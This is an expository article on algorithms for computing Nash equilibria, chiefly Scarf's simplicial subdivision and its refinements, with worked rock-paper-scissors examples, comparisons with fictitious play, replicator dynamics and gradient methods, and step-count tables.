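# Computing Nash equilibria with Scarf's simplicial subdivision and fictitious play, compared with gradient and replicator methods

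## Symmetric games and what it means to compute an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one participant depends on what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant could gain by changing only their own behaviour. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many participants and choices has at least one such equilibrium. His proof gives no procedure for finding it, but researchers have since proposed many. Four of these work in very different ways: Herbert Scarf's simplicial subdivision of 1967, which moves through a grid of candidate solutions; fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951; replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology; and gradient descent, a general-purpose technique that reduces a measure of error step by step. Before using any of them, we need to define what counts as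 a solution.

### Players, actions and mixtures

A finite game has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff rule that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. Each player wants a high payoff. Nash (1951) assumed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that players choose independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions and the same payoff rule. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. In the version used here, a player gets −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie, and a positive number w for a win. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

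| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | w |
| paper | w | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | w | 0 |

The game is zero-sum if and only if w = 1, the value at which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

No pair of actions in rock-paper-scissors is stable, because after a tie either player could have won by switching, and after a decided round the loser could have. Stability therefore requires randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) uses the term "mixture" for a mixed strategy that every player of a symmetric game uses. The mixtures form a simplex, which is a segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents always playing one action. A mixture in rock-paper-scissors is a point x = (x1, x2, x3)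 of the triangle, where x1, x2 and x3 are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors.

Looking for one mixture shared by all players makes the search much simpler but misses equilibria in which players use different mixtures. Such equilibria are common even in tiny games. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, showed that a symmetric game with two actions always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but the players may have to take different actions in it. If two people each choose left or right, and both earn 1 when their choices differ and 0 when they match, the equilibria without randomising are left-right and right-left. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player flips a coin and earns 1/2 on average.

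### Deviation payoffs and regret

Suppose everyone follows the mixture x, and one player considers always playing action a instead. The deviation payoff u_a(x) is what that player can expect to earn while all the others keep to x. For rock-paper-scissors it comes straight from the rows of the table:

u1 = −x2 + w x3

u2 = w x1 − x3

u3 = −x1 + w x2

With more than two players, the calculation must cover every combination of the opponents' random choices. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman work through a game in which each of three players names a number from 1 to 3. A player who alone names a earns a, two players who both name a each earn −a, and if all three agree they earn nothing. Suppose the players name 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If a player names 1, both opponents avoid it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and exactly one also names it with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,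 so the deviation payoff is 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63. The payoffs for naming 2 and 3 are −0.5 and −0.36. In general, if x_a is the probability of naming a, the payoff for naming a is a(1 − x_a)(1 − 3x_a). This is quadratic, whereas the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors are linear, and the degree of such polynomials can rise with every added player.

The average payoff is what a player expects from following the mixture like everyone else:

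ū(x) = sum over all actions a of x_a u_a(x)

and the regret of the mixture is the most that one player could gain by leaving it:

reg(x) = the largest value of u_a(x) − ū(x) over all actions a

Only single actions need checking, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the best of them. For the same reason, regret is never negative. In the number-naming game, the average payoff at (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) is 0.063 − 0.25 − 0.144 = −0.331. The best action, 1, has payoff 0.63, so the regret is 0.63 + 0.331 = 0.961. The others name 2 or 3 with probability 0.9, so a single player would do much better by naming 1.

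A mixture with zero regret is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Nash gave an equivalent test that is often easier to use. It requires every action that the players use with positive probability to be a best response, meaning that no other action has a higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies.

At the rock corner of the triangle, x = (1, 0, 0), the three deviation payoffs are 0, w and −1, and the average is 0. The regret is therefore w, the gain from switching to paper. At the centre, where each action has probability one third, the three deviation payoffs and the average all equal (w − 1)/3, so the regret is zero. The centre is the only symmetric equilibrium. On an edge, where players use just two actions, one action beats the other and earns strictly more, and in the interior the three payoffs are equal only at the centre. The game is a convenient test because changing w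 does not move the equilibrium but can change whether a search method reaches it.

### Why the answer is usually approximate

The probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be irrational. Nash's paper contains a small three-player poker game with a single equilibrium, in which one of the probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. He remarked that analysis of much more complex games "might only be feasible using approximate computational methods". The usual target is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium, a mixture whose regret is at most some small number ε. Doubling all payoffs doubles all regrets, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

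A mixture with small regret can be far from any equilibrium. In a two-action game where A pays 0.01 more than B whatever the others do, the only equilibrium has everyone playing A. The mixture in which everyone plays B has a regret of just 0.01, but it lies at the opposite end of the segment of possible mixtures. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, distinguishes the "almost" problem, finding a point that nearly satisfies the conditions for a solution, from the "near" problem, finding a point close to a true solution. An algorithm that solves the first may not solve the second. Still, low regret is what matters to a player who cares little about small gains, and anyone can check it by computing the deviation payoffs once.

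### The Nash map and Brouwer's theorem

To prove that equilibria exist, Nash built a function that moves every non-equilibrium and leaves every equilibrium alone. In a symmetric game it takes the following form. Let g_a(x) be the advantage of action a over the average, or zero if there is none:

g_a(x) = max(0, u_a(x) − ū(x))

Then the Nash map B sends the mixture x to a new mixture whose probabilities are

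B_a(x) = (x_a + g_a(x)) / (1 + sum of all g)

The map adds a bonus to the probability of each action with an above-average payoff, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one again. At the rock corner, only paper has an advantage, w, so the map sends (1, 0, 0) to (1/(1 + w), w/(1 + w), 0).

The fixed points of B, where B(x) = x, are exactly the symmetric equilibria. At a symmetric equilibrium the regret is zero, so every g_a(x) is zero and B(x) = x. Conversely, suppose B(x) = x and let G be the sum of all the g_a(x). Multiplying out the formula gives x_a G = g_a(x) for every action a. Because ū(x) is an average over the actions in use, at least one of those actions earns no more than ū(x). For that action g_a(x) is zero while x_a is positive, so G must be zero. Then no action earns more than the average, so the regret is zero and x is a symmetric equilibrium.

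By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a segment, the theorem means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal. A simplex is compact and convex, and B is continuous, so every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium.

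Nash's argument is slightly longer because he wanted the result for all finite games. His function acts on a list of mixed strategies, one per player, and he noted that it sends symmetric lists to symmetric lists. The symmetric lists form a convex set, so Brouwer's theorem applies inside it. His earlier proof, from 1950, used Shizuo Kakutani's more general fixed-point theorem, and he considered the version with Brouwer's theorem a considerable improvement.

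### Why repeating the map does not find the equilibrium

Repeatedly applying a function from any starting point leads to a fixed point if the function brings any two points closer together by a fixed factor each time. As Yannakakis points out, Brouwer's theorem also covers many functions without this property. We therefore can't rely on the theorem alone to show that the mixture will settle if we keep applying B.

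Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with w = 1, shows the failure. The average payoff is always zero, so the steps are easy to compute by hand. From the mixture (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) the map goes to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), then to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), then to (2/5, 1/5, 2/5). This last mixture is the starting one with each action's share moved to the action that beats it. Six more steps return the mixture to exactly (1/5, 2/5, 2/5). Regret cycles through the values 1/5, 1/6 and 1/4.

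Starting closer to the equilibrium does not help much. If a mixture has the form (a, b, b) with b larger than a, and r is the ratio b/a, three applications of the map produce a mixture of the same shape, with the shares moved among the actions as before and a new ratio of 3 − 2/r. A ratio of 1 corresponds to the equilibrium and a ratio of 2 to the nine-step loop. If r starts at 1.1, it rises to 1.18, 1.31, 1.47 and on towards 2, so the mixture moves away from the equilibrium. From pure rock, the mixture reaches (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) after four steps and then approaches the same loop from outside. The bonus always goes to actions that do well against the current mixture, but those actions no longer do well once they have gained enough weight.

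*Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) studied the version with a separate mixed strategy for each player in two-player, two-action games, and found three types of motion, depending on the game. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes the motion as trivial when one action is better whatever the opponent does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It calls the dynamics elliptic, a mathematical term for a rotating kind of motion, in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The third type includes the game of chicken.

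For some games, no better-behaved map can replace B. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every continuous, deterministic rule that computes the next state from the present one alone. Its example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed six-sided path. Under any such rule, some starting points in this game lead to a cycle, to a resting place that is not an equilibrium, or away from an equilibrium. The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. But for approximate equilibria, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and ε up to about 0.09, the set of games on which every such rule fails has positive measure.

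Convergent rules exist for nondegenerate games. The simplest one described in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing down near any other. Running this rule requires already knowing the equilibrium. The paper reports that nobody has yet found a rule that is both quick to evaluate at each step and convergent in all games.

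### Complete and incomplete methods

A complete method returns an ε-equilibrium in every game, for any ε above zero, given enough time. An incomplete method may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, or never settle. Scarf's simplicial subdivision is complete. It labels each point of a grid by the direction in which the Nash map moves it, rather than applying the map repeatedly. Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result, then ensures that a suitable cell of the grid exists. The method can be slow, since finding equilibria is hard in the worst case. Repeated application of the Nash map, replicator dynamics and gradient descent are all incomplete.

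An incomplete method's answer is as trustworthy as a complete method's once its regret has been checked, which takes little computation. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman run their incomplete methods from many starting mixtures for a fixed number of steps, then discard every endpoint whose regret exceeds ε. Any endpoint that remains is an ε-equilibrium, but they cannot know in advance whether any will remain.

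Fictitious play is an incomplete method, though it is easy to mistake for a complete one. It counts how often each action has occurred, treats the proportions as a mixture, finds the best response to that mixture, and adds one to that response's count. In some games the proportions circle the equilibrium indefinitely, even though every step uses the whole history of play and compares all the actions, including those nobody has used so far. Because it uses this history, fictitious play falls outside the class of rules that Milionis and colleagues ruled out.

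## How Scarf's method walks through a labelled grid

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the Nash map has a fixed point, but applying the map repeatedly may never reach it. In the 1960s the Yale economist Herbert Scarf found a procedure that always ends, after finitely many steps, at an approximate fixed point. Scarf was interested in markets, where economists had proved in the 1950s that, under suitable assumptions, some set of prices balances supply and demand for every good. According to an account from the Econometric Society, Scarf was the first to compute such prices, about fifteen years later. He published the method in a discussion paper, *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (Scarf, 1966), and in a journal the following year. It works for any continuous function from a simplex to itself, including the Nash map.

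Before Scarf, a well-known proof of Brouwer's theorem cut the simplex into a grid of small cells, labelled their corners, and used Emanuel Sperner's 1928 lemma to show that at least one cell has every label. Scarf complained that the lemma suggests no procedure for finding that cell "other than an exhaustive search of all subsimplices" (quoted in Ivanov 2019, *The lemmas of Alexander and Sperner*). He avoided this search with an idea from Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, whose 1964 algorithm for two-player games follows a path that cannot branch. Scarf found a path of the same kind through the cells.

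In 1967 Scarf also proved that every game with a property called balancedness has a non-empty core, a result that is easy to confuse with this one. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no group of players could improve on by acting together. The name "Scarf's lemma" usually refers to a step in this proof. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives a shorter proof and cites Scarf's core paper and his fixed-point paper separately. Both results use path-following, but the core theorem is not a method for computing Nash equilibria.

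### Cells and labels

The method starts with a whole number d. The grid points are the mixtures whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/d. Rock-paper-scissors with d = 4 has 15 grid points, and lines through them parallel to the sides cut the triangle of mixtures into 16 small triangles, called cells. We can write the points in quarters, so that (2,1,1) means the mixture (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

With n actions, each cell has n corners. *Approximated fixed points* (Dohmen and Schoeber, 1975) describes the standard subdivision, which has d^(n−1) cells. Dropping one corner of a cell leaves a face with n − 1 corners, which is a side of the small triangle when n = 3. Each face belongs to exactly two cells, or to only one if it lies on the boundary of the simplex, and the walk depends on this property.

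Every grid point now gets a label, which is the number of an action in use whose payoff is no higher than the average. There is always at least one such action, since the average is taken over the actions in use. It gets no bonus from the Nash map, so its probability shrinks unless the mixture is an equilibrium. Any qualifying action will do, but the examples here take the one with the lowest payoff, and the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie.

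Yannakakis states a slightly broader rule, which allows the label of any action whose probability shrinks under the map. The two rules can allow different labels. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2, rock earns −1/8 at the mixture (2,1,1), slightly above the average of −5/32. But paper earns much more and gets a much larger bonus, so the map still cuts the probability of rock from 1/2 to 17/38, or about 0.447. The broader rule therefore allows label 1 (rock) or label 3 (scissors) at this point, while the narrower one allows only label 3.

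The method looks for a fully labelled cell, one whose corners carry all n labels. Each action earns no more than the average payoff at one of that cell's corners. Payoffs change little across a small cell, so the regret is low everywhere in it.

The label is always an action in use, so a grid point where nobody plays scissors never has label 3, and the corner where everyone plays rock must have label 1. By Sperner's lemma, any labelling that follows this rule on the boundary has an odd number of fully labelled cells, and therefore at least one, whatever the labels in the interior.

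### Why the walk cannot repeat or get stuck

We can treat each cell as a room and call a face a door if its n − 1 corners carry the labels 1 to n − 1, once each. In a triangle, a door is a side with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other. De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues (2018), in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*, reduce the lemma to the observation that a house with an odd number of openings must have a room with an odd number of openings.

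A cell with at least one door has either one or two, depending on the label of the corner that is not on that door. If that label is n, the cell is fully labelled and has no other door, because every other face includes the corner labelled n. If the label is some k below n, exactly two corners of the cell have label k. Dropping either of them leaves a door, and dropping any other corner does not, so the cell has two doors.

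The walk enters through a door on the boundary of the simplex. If the first cell is fully labelled, the search ends. Otherwise the cell has exactly one other door, so the walk must go through it into the next cell, where the same rule applies.

The walk never returns to a cell. Suppose it did, and consider the first cell it enters for a second time. On the earlier visit, the walk used both of that cell's doors, one to enter and the other to leave, so it would have to return from the cell just before or just after it on the path. But then it would have entered that neighbour a second time even earlier, which contradicts the choice of cell. If the cell is the very first one, one of its doors leads outside the simplex, and the same argument applies to the other. Van der Laan and Talman (1987) give this proof in *Computing economic equilibria by variable dimension algorithms* and trace the principle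 behind it to Lemke and Howson.

The grid has finitely many cells, so a walk that never repeats a cell must stop, either in a fully labelled cell or at a door that leads out of the simplex. If the boundary has only one door, the walk cannot leave by it without returning to the first cell, so it must stop in a fully labelled cell. If the boundary has several doors, the walk may leave through another one, and the search then has to continue along the boundary.

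### Five cells in rock-paper-scissors

For w = 1/2, the 15 grid points have the labels below. Everyone plays rock at the bottom left, paper at the bottom right and scissors at the top.

```
                3
              3   2
            3   2   2
          3   3   1   2
        1   1   1   1   2
```

On each side of the triangle only two actions are in use, and the one that loses to the other has the lower payoff, so it determines the label. Every point on the bottom side therefore has rock's label except the paper corner, where rock is not in use. At the first of the three interior points, (2,1,1), the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors are −1/8, 0 and −3/8, so the label is 3. At (1,2,1) they are −3/8, −1/8 and 0, so the label is 1. At (1,1,2) they are 0, −3/8 and −1/8, so the label is 2.

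A door is a segment with ends labelled 1 and 2. The walk enters through the only door on the boundary, between (1,3,0) and (0,4,0), next to the paper corner.

| cell | new corner and its label | all corners, with labels | the walk leaves between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,3,1), label 2 | (1,3,0): 1, (0,4,0): 2, (0,3,1): 2 | (1,3,0) and (0,3,1) |
| 2 | (1,2,1), label 1 | (1,3,0): 1, (0,3,1): 2, (1,2,1): 1 | (0,3,1) and (1,2,1) |
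| 3 | (0,2,2), label 2 | (0,3,1): 2, (1,2,1): 1, (0,2,2): 2 | (1,2,1) and (0,2,2) |
| 4 | (1,1,2), label 2 | (1,2,1): 1, (0,2,2): 2, (1,1,2): 2 | (1,2,1) and (1,1,2) |
| 5 | (2,1,1), label 3 | (1,2,1): 1, (1,1,2): 2, (2,1,1): 3 | the cell has every label |

At each step, the new corner repeats one of the two labels on the door, and the walk drops the old corner with that label. In cell 1, the new corner (0,3,1) has label 2, so the walk drops (0,4,0), the other corner labelled 2. To find the next corner, it adds the two remaining corners and subtracts the dropped one: (1,3,0) + (0,3,1) − (0,4,0) = (1,2,1).

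Dohmen and Schoeber give a rule of this kind for any number of actions. They keep the corners of a cell in a fixed circular order. To replace a corner, they add its two neighbours in that order and subtract the corner. If the result has a negative entry, the face is on the boundary. A computer therefore needs to store only the current cell and calculate payoffs only at the points it meets, which here means seven labels out of fifteen.

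The fifth cell is the central one, and its midpoint happens to be the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The regret at the cell's corners is 5/32, or about 0.16. A finer grid would produce a smaller cell.

The outcome can depend on which label we choose when the rule allows more than one. Suppose we follow the broader rule and give (2,1,1) the label 1. The central cell then has labels 1, 2 and 1, and the walk continues into a sixth cell, whose new corner (2,0,2) has label 3. That cell has all three labels, but it doesn't contain the equilibrium, since paper has probability at most 1/4 everywhere in it.

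Sperner's original argument counts doors instead of following them. Let e be the number of fully labelled cells and f the number of cells with two doors. Let h be the number of doors on the boundary and g the number inside. Counting each door once for every cell it belongs to gives e + 2f from the side of the cells and h + 2g from the side of the doors, so

e + 2f = h + 2g

In the example, this equation is 1 + 8 = 1 + 8. The equation implies that e is odd whenever h is odd. The number h counts the fully labelled cells in a smaller problem, on the side where nobody plays action n. Repeating the argument reduces the problem to a segment with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other. The label must change an odd number of times along the segment, so h is odd there and at every stage above.

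Ivanov points out that this classical proof already contains the walk, though many people regard it as a pure existence proof. To find the walk, one only has to record which cells share a door. D. I. A. Cohen published a path-following proof of Sperner's lemma in 1967, the same year as Scarf's article. Cohen's proof deals with one dimension at a time and does not specify where the first door is.

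### Finding the first door

With three actions, one can find a door by checking the labels along one side. With ten actions, that side is a simplex of dimension eight, and checking all of it would require the kind of exhaustive search that the walk is meant to avoid. The method instead finds the door by the same kind of walk on that side, which needs a starting door on a still smaller side, and so on down to a single corner.

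Consider first a game with two actions, in which a player earns 1 for choosing the same action as the opponent and 0 otherwise. The deviation payoffs are x1 and x2. On a grid of fifths, from the corner where everyone plays action 1 to the corner where everyone plays action 2, the labels are

1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2

The cells are now segments, and a door is a single point with label 1. The walk starts at the left-hand corner and immediately reaches a fully labelled segment. Two other segments are fully labelled, one in the middle and one at the right-hand end. Each of the three contains one of the game's three symmetric equilibria, which are at the two corners and the midpoint. The walk reaches only the first segment, because the other two are the ends of a separate path along the points labelled 1 between them.

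We now add a third action whose payoff is always 2. It is better than the other two whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium has everyone playing it. The two-action game becomes the bottom side of a triangle, and each of the three fully labelled segments on that side becomes a door into the triangle.

The walk enters the triangle through the segment between (5,0,0) and (4,1,0). It passes through eleven cells, none with all three labels, and comes back out through the segment between (3,2,0) and (2,3,0). It then continues along the bottom side from (2,3,0) to (1,4,0), both labelled 1, and reaches the third door, the segment between (1,4,0) and (0,5,0). It enters the triangle again there and after nine more cells arrives at the corner where everyone plays action 3, having visited 20 of the 25 cells.

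The general rule combines these moves. List the actions in some order, and let the k-side be the part of the simplex that uses only the first k actions. The walk starts at the corner of action 1. While it is on the k-side, it moves through faces that carry the labels 1 to k − 1, and one of three things happens in each cell:

- The cell has another door inside the k-side. The walk goes through it.
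- The cell has all the labels from 1 to k. It is then itself a door of the next larger side, and the walk goes up into the one cell there that has it as a face. If k = n, the search is finished.
- The cell's other door is on the boundary of the k-side. By the boundary rule, it can only be on the part where nobody plays action k, because a point where nobody plays action j never has label j. So the door is a cell of the (k−1)-side, and the walk goes down and continues from there.

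Ivanov proves that every position on this longer path has exactly two neighbours, except the starting corner and the fully labelled cells of the whole simplex, which have one each. The argument against repetition therefore still applies, and a walk that starts at the corner must end in a fully labelled cell. Other paths join the remaining fully labelled cells in pairs, which proves again that the total number of fully labelled cells is odd. According to Ivanov, following this path is equivalent to one of Scarf's algorithms.

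### Scarf's original version

Scarf's 1967 method used a finite list of points in the simplex and what he called primitive sets, rather than a subdivision into triangles or tetrahedra. With three actions, the simplex is a triangle, and a primitive set consists of three points from the list. Lines through these points, each parallel to a different side, must enclose a smaller triangle of the same shape, with the three points on its boundary and no listed point strictly inside. A later paper, *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets*, describes the method as a systematic search through a sequence of such sets.

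Primitive sets play the role of cells. If we remove one point from a primitive set, in general exactly one other point in the list can replace it, just as exactly one cell lies on the other side of a door. To handle the boundary, Scarf added artificial points to the list, one for each side of the simplex. These "slack vectors" came from linear programming, and Ivanov explains that they join the stages in different dimensions into one path.

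The idea does not depend on geometry. *Beyond Sperner's lemma* (Ivanov, 2019) analyses a recent proof of Brouwer's theorem by Petri and Voorneveld that needs only a finite set of points and several rankings of them. The proof replaces cells with "dominant" sets. A set is dominant if no point ranks above the set's lowest member in every relevant ranking at once. The proof counts these sets as Sperner counted cells, and the equation becomes e + 2f = 1 + 2g, so e is again odd.

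Harold Kuhn and Curtis Eaves soon adapted the method to triangulations like the one in the example. Kuhn's algorithms of 1968 and 1969 use the boundary rule of Sperner's lemma. Scarf's method uses the opposite rule, which gives a boundary point the label of an unused action. In van der Laan and Talman's description of a market, a boundary point gets the label of a good whose price is zero, and an interior point gets the label of a good with the greatest excess demand. The labels thus mark what the adjustment would increase.

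With this opposite rule, a very coarse grid may have no fully labelled cell. For example, if the whole triangle is one cell, its corners may be labelled 3, 3 and 1. Van der Laan and Talman therefore require a grid so fine that no cell touches every side of the simplex.

Dohmen and Schoeber's labelling makes the starting door easy to find. They label each boundary point with its lowest-numbered unused action, and each interior point with the lowest-numbered action whose probability does not shrink. A door is then a face that carries every label except that of the first action. The boundary has only one door, near the corner where everyone plays the first action, so the method can start there without searching for it or climbing from one side to the next.

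In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2 and the grid of quarters, this rule gives (4,0,0) label 2 and (3,1,0) label 3, so the segment between them is the door. The interior points (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2) get labels 2, 3 and 1. The walk then reaches the corners (3,0,1), (2,1,1), (2,2,0), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2), in that order. The last corner completes the central cell, which is again the fifth cell of the walk, although this walk comes from the rock corner instead of the paper corner.

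Both versions must start on the boundary, however far away the equilibrium is. If the final cell is too large, the user has to choose a finer grid and start again from the boundary, even though the first walk has shown roughly where to look.

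## How later versions restart on finer grids

Restarting the rock-paper-scissors walk from the boundary takes more work on a grid of eighths than on the grid of quarters. From the door next to the paper corner, the walk passes through 12 cells instead of five and needs 14 labels instead of seven. It ends in the cell that contains the equilibrium.

Dohmen and Schoeber estimated the length of such walks by averaging the shortest route over all the cells where a walk might end. In a simplex of dimension m, which has m + 1 actions, they arrived at about

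d (m²/8 + m/2 − 1/4)

cells. For a triangle, this gives 5 cells on the grid of quarters and 10 on the grid of eighths. Every halving of the cell size doubles the walk, wherever the equilibrium is. McLennan and Tourky (2005), in *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, point out that each step replaces only one corner, so the walk cannot speed up while it is still far from a solution.

### A stack of grids

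In 1972 Curtis Eaves published a way to continue from a coarse grid to a finer one without starting again. He stacked grids with d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in layers, and filled the space between neighbouring layers with cells that have one more dimension than the layers. With two actions, the layers are divided segments and the cells between them are triangles, and with three actions, the layers are divided triangles and the cells between them are tetrahedra.

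A door in the stack is a face that carries all n labels, so every fully labelled cell of a layer is a door between the spaces above and below it. The top layer is the whole simplex, undivided, and its corners carry all the labels, so the walk enters there. The walk cannot leave through a side of the stack, because at least one action is not in use there and its label is missing. It also cannot leave through the top, which has only one door, and it cannot repeat a cell. Since there are finitely many cells above any layer, the walk must eventually pass below every layer, and each crossing gives a fully labelled cell of that layer's grid.

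Suppose two players each choose action 1 or 2. If their choices match, both earn nothing. If they differ, the player who chose action 1 earns 7 and the other earns 3. If t is the probability of action 2, the deviation payoffs are 7t and 3(1 − t), which are equal at t = 0.3. Grid points below 0.3 have label 1 and those above it have label 2. The walk starts at the segment [0, 1] and moves to [0, 1/2], then [1/4, 1/2], then [1/4, 3/8]. This is ordinary bisection, and each halving takes two triangles. Reaching a grid with d = 1024 therefore takes 20 triangles, while a walk from the corner t = 0 on that grid would cross 308 segments.

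With more actions, the walk may return to a coarser layer and then re-enter the finer layer at a different place. According to *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets*, the refinement method for primitive sets also sometimes returns to a problem it has already solved, and may do so several times in a row before it advances again.

### The sandwich method

Orin Merrill used only two layers at a time, as did Harold Kuhn and James MacKinnon later in their sandwich method. The lower layer has the true labels, and the upper layer has artificial ones chosen so that exactly one of its cells is fully labelled, where we expect a solution. The walk enters through that cell and continues until it exits through the lower layer.

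In the game above, suppose we guess that t is about 0.8 and use a grid of eighths. We give the upper points up to 6/8 the label 1, and the points 7/8 and 1 the label 2. The walk enters between 6/8 and 7/8 and moves left, with 1s above it and 2s below. Between 3/8 and 2/8 the lower labels change from 2 to 1, and the walk leaves through that segment, which contains 0.3. For the next round we choose a finer grid and place the artificial door at the segment just found. A good guess makes the walk short. The grid can also become ten times finer in one round, whereas Eaves's stack has to go through every doubling. The artificial labels take almost no computation, because we don't have to compute payoffs for them.

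### Starting at any grid point

In 1979 Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman removed the extra dimension. Their walk starts at a single grid point and passes through segments, triangles and higher-dimensional cells as it collects labels. *Variable Dimension Complexes Part I* calls such methods variable-dimension algorithms, because the cells along the walk change dimension.

Each label has a direction, which moves one unit of probability from the labelled action to its neighbour in a fixed circular order. Here the moves are from rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. The starting point's label determines the first direction. When the walk meets a second label, it enters the region between the two directions and moves through triangles there, using doors that carry both labels. With more actions, a third label would open a three-dimensional region. If the walk reaches the edge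 of its region, it drops a direction and continues in one fewer dimension.

We now restart rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2 on the grid of eighths. We start at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), or (4,2,2) in eighths, because that corner completed the central cell in the earlier walk on quarters.

| cell | new corner and its label | corners kept |
|---|---|---|
| point | (4,2,2), label 3 | (4,2,2) |
| segment | (4,3,1), label 1 | (4,2,2), (4,3,1) |
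| first triangle | (3,3,2), label 1 | (4,2,2), (3,3,2) |
| second triangle | (3,2,3), label 3 | (3,3,2), (3,2,3) |
| third triangle | (2,3,3), label 2 | the cell has every label |

The walk needs five labels instead of 14, and it ends in the same cell as the walk from the boundary.

### Labels that record how far a point moves

A whole-number label identifies one action but doesn't record how far f moves the point x. A vector label records the whole displacement, x − f(x). With vector labels, a cell is complete if some weighted average of its corners' vectors is zero, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Averaging the corners with the same weights gives a point in the cell that is an exact fixed point of the linear approximation that matches f at the corners. To decide which corner to drop, the program solves a small system of linear equations, as in linear programming.

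In the two-action game, whole-number labels on the grid of quarters narrow the equilibrium only to the interval between 1/4 and 1/2, so the natural guess is the midpoint, 0.375. If we use the payoff difference 3 − 10t as the vector, its values at the two ends are 0.5 and −2, and the straight line between them crosses zero at exactly 0.3.

The result depends on the function being interpolated. Interpolating the displacement under the Nash map along the same segment gives 0.3625, hardly better than the midpoint. The Nash map ignores negative advantages, so it has a kink at the equilibrium, where a straight line fits badly. For smooth functions, the error of linear interpolation shrinks with the square of the cell size, so halving the cell size typically divides the error by about four.

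Kamiya and Talman (1989), in *Simplicial algorithm to find zero points of a function with special structure*, combined vector labels with a variable-dimension path that can start from any interior point. The path resembles an economic adjustment process. At first, it lowers the components with negative function values, all in the same proportion, and raises those with positive values.

Each step takes more computing time with vector labels. Dohmen and Schoeber also tried whole-number labels in Eaves's stack, but found that the extra steps took more time than the faster steps saved. They warned, however, that inverting a matrix from scratch at every step becomes prohibitively slow in high dimensions, and suggested updating the previous inverse instead.

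### How many steps the stack takes

Dohmen and Schoeber tested Eaves's method with vector labels on four families of smooth functions, with six choices of dimension from 3 to 18. The table shows the average number of steps needed to find a point that the function moves by less than the stated accuracy. The last column is their estimate for a single fixed grid.

| dimension | accuracy 10⁻² | accuracy 10⁻⁵ | accuracy 10⁻⁸ | fixed grid, 10⁻⁸ |
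|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 53 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 24 | 74 | 133 | 20,000 |
| 9 | 54 | 129 | 245 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 88 | 237 | 387 | 140,000 |
| 15 | 90 | 342 | 563 | 290,000 |
| 18 | 149 | 483 | 730 | 240,000 |

The stack saves steps because each doubling of d takes an estimated (m² + 7m + 8)/8 steps in dimension m, whether the grid is coarse or fine. That is about 57 steps in dimension 18. On a fixed grid, the number of steps is proportional to d. In dimension 18, the runs reached an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ after about 12 doublings, when d was only a few thousand, which fits the square rule for smooth functions. For another function, with a kink at its fixed point, the same accuracy in the same dimension took 26 doublings and 2,112 steps. A fixed grid that fine would have needed about three billion steps.

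None of these functions came from a game. The closest was a market with ten goods and five traders, taken from Scarf's work. It needed 892 steps, about twice the estimate, to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁵. Scarf's fixed-grid run on the same market took only 12% of the steps predicted by the fixed-grid estimate, so a walk from the boundary can be much shorter than estimated. The accuracy figures also depend on how far the function moves points. If the market's adjustment were a thousand times smaller, the method would follow the same path but the accuracy figure would be a thousand times better, so regret is a more meaningful test for games.

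### One simplex for each player

In a game without symmetry, each player needs a separate mixed strategy, so the search space is a product of simplices, one per player. If each player has two actions, the space is a square for two players and a cube for three. *Simplicial Variable Dimension Algorithms for Solving the Nonlinear Complementarity Problem* (van der Laan, Talman and Van der Heyden, 1987) extended the variable-dimension method to general labellings of such products. The nonlinear complementarity problem has the same form as Nash's best-response test for an equilibrium.

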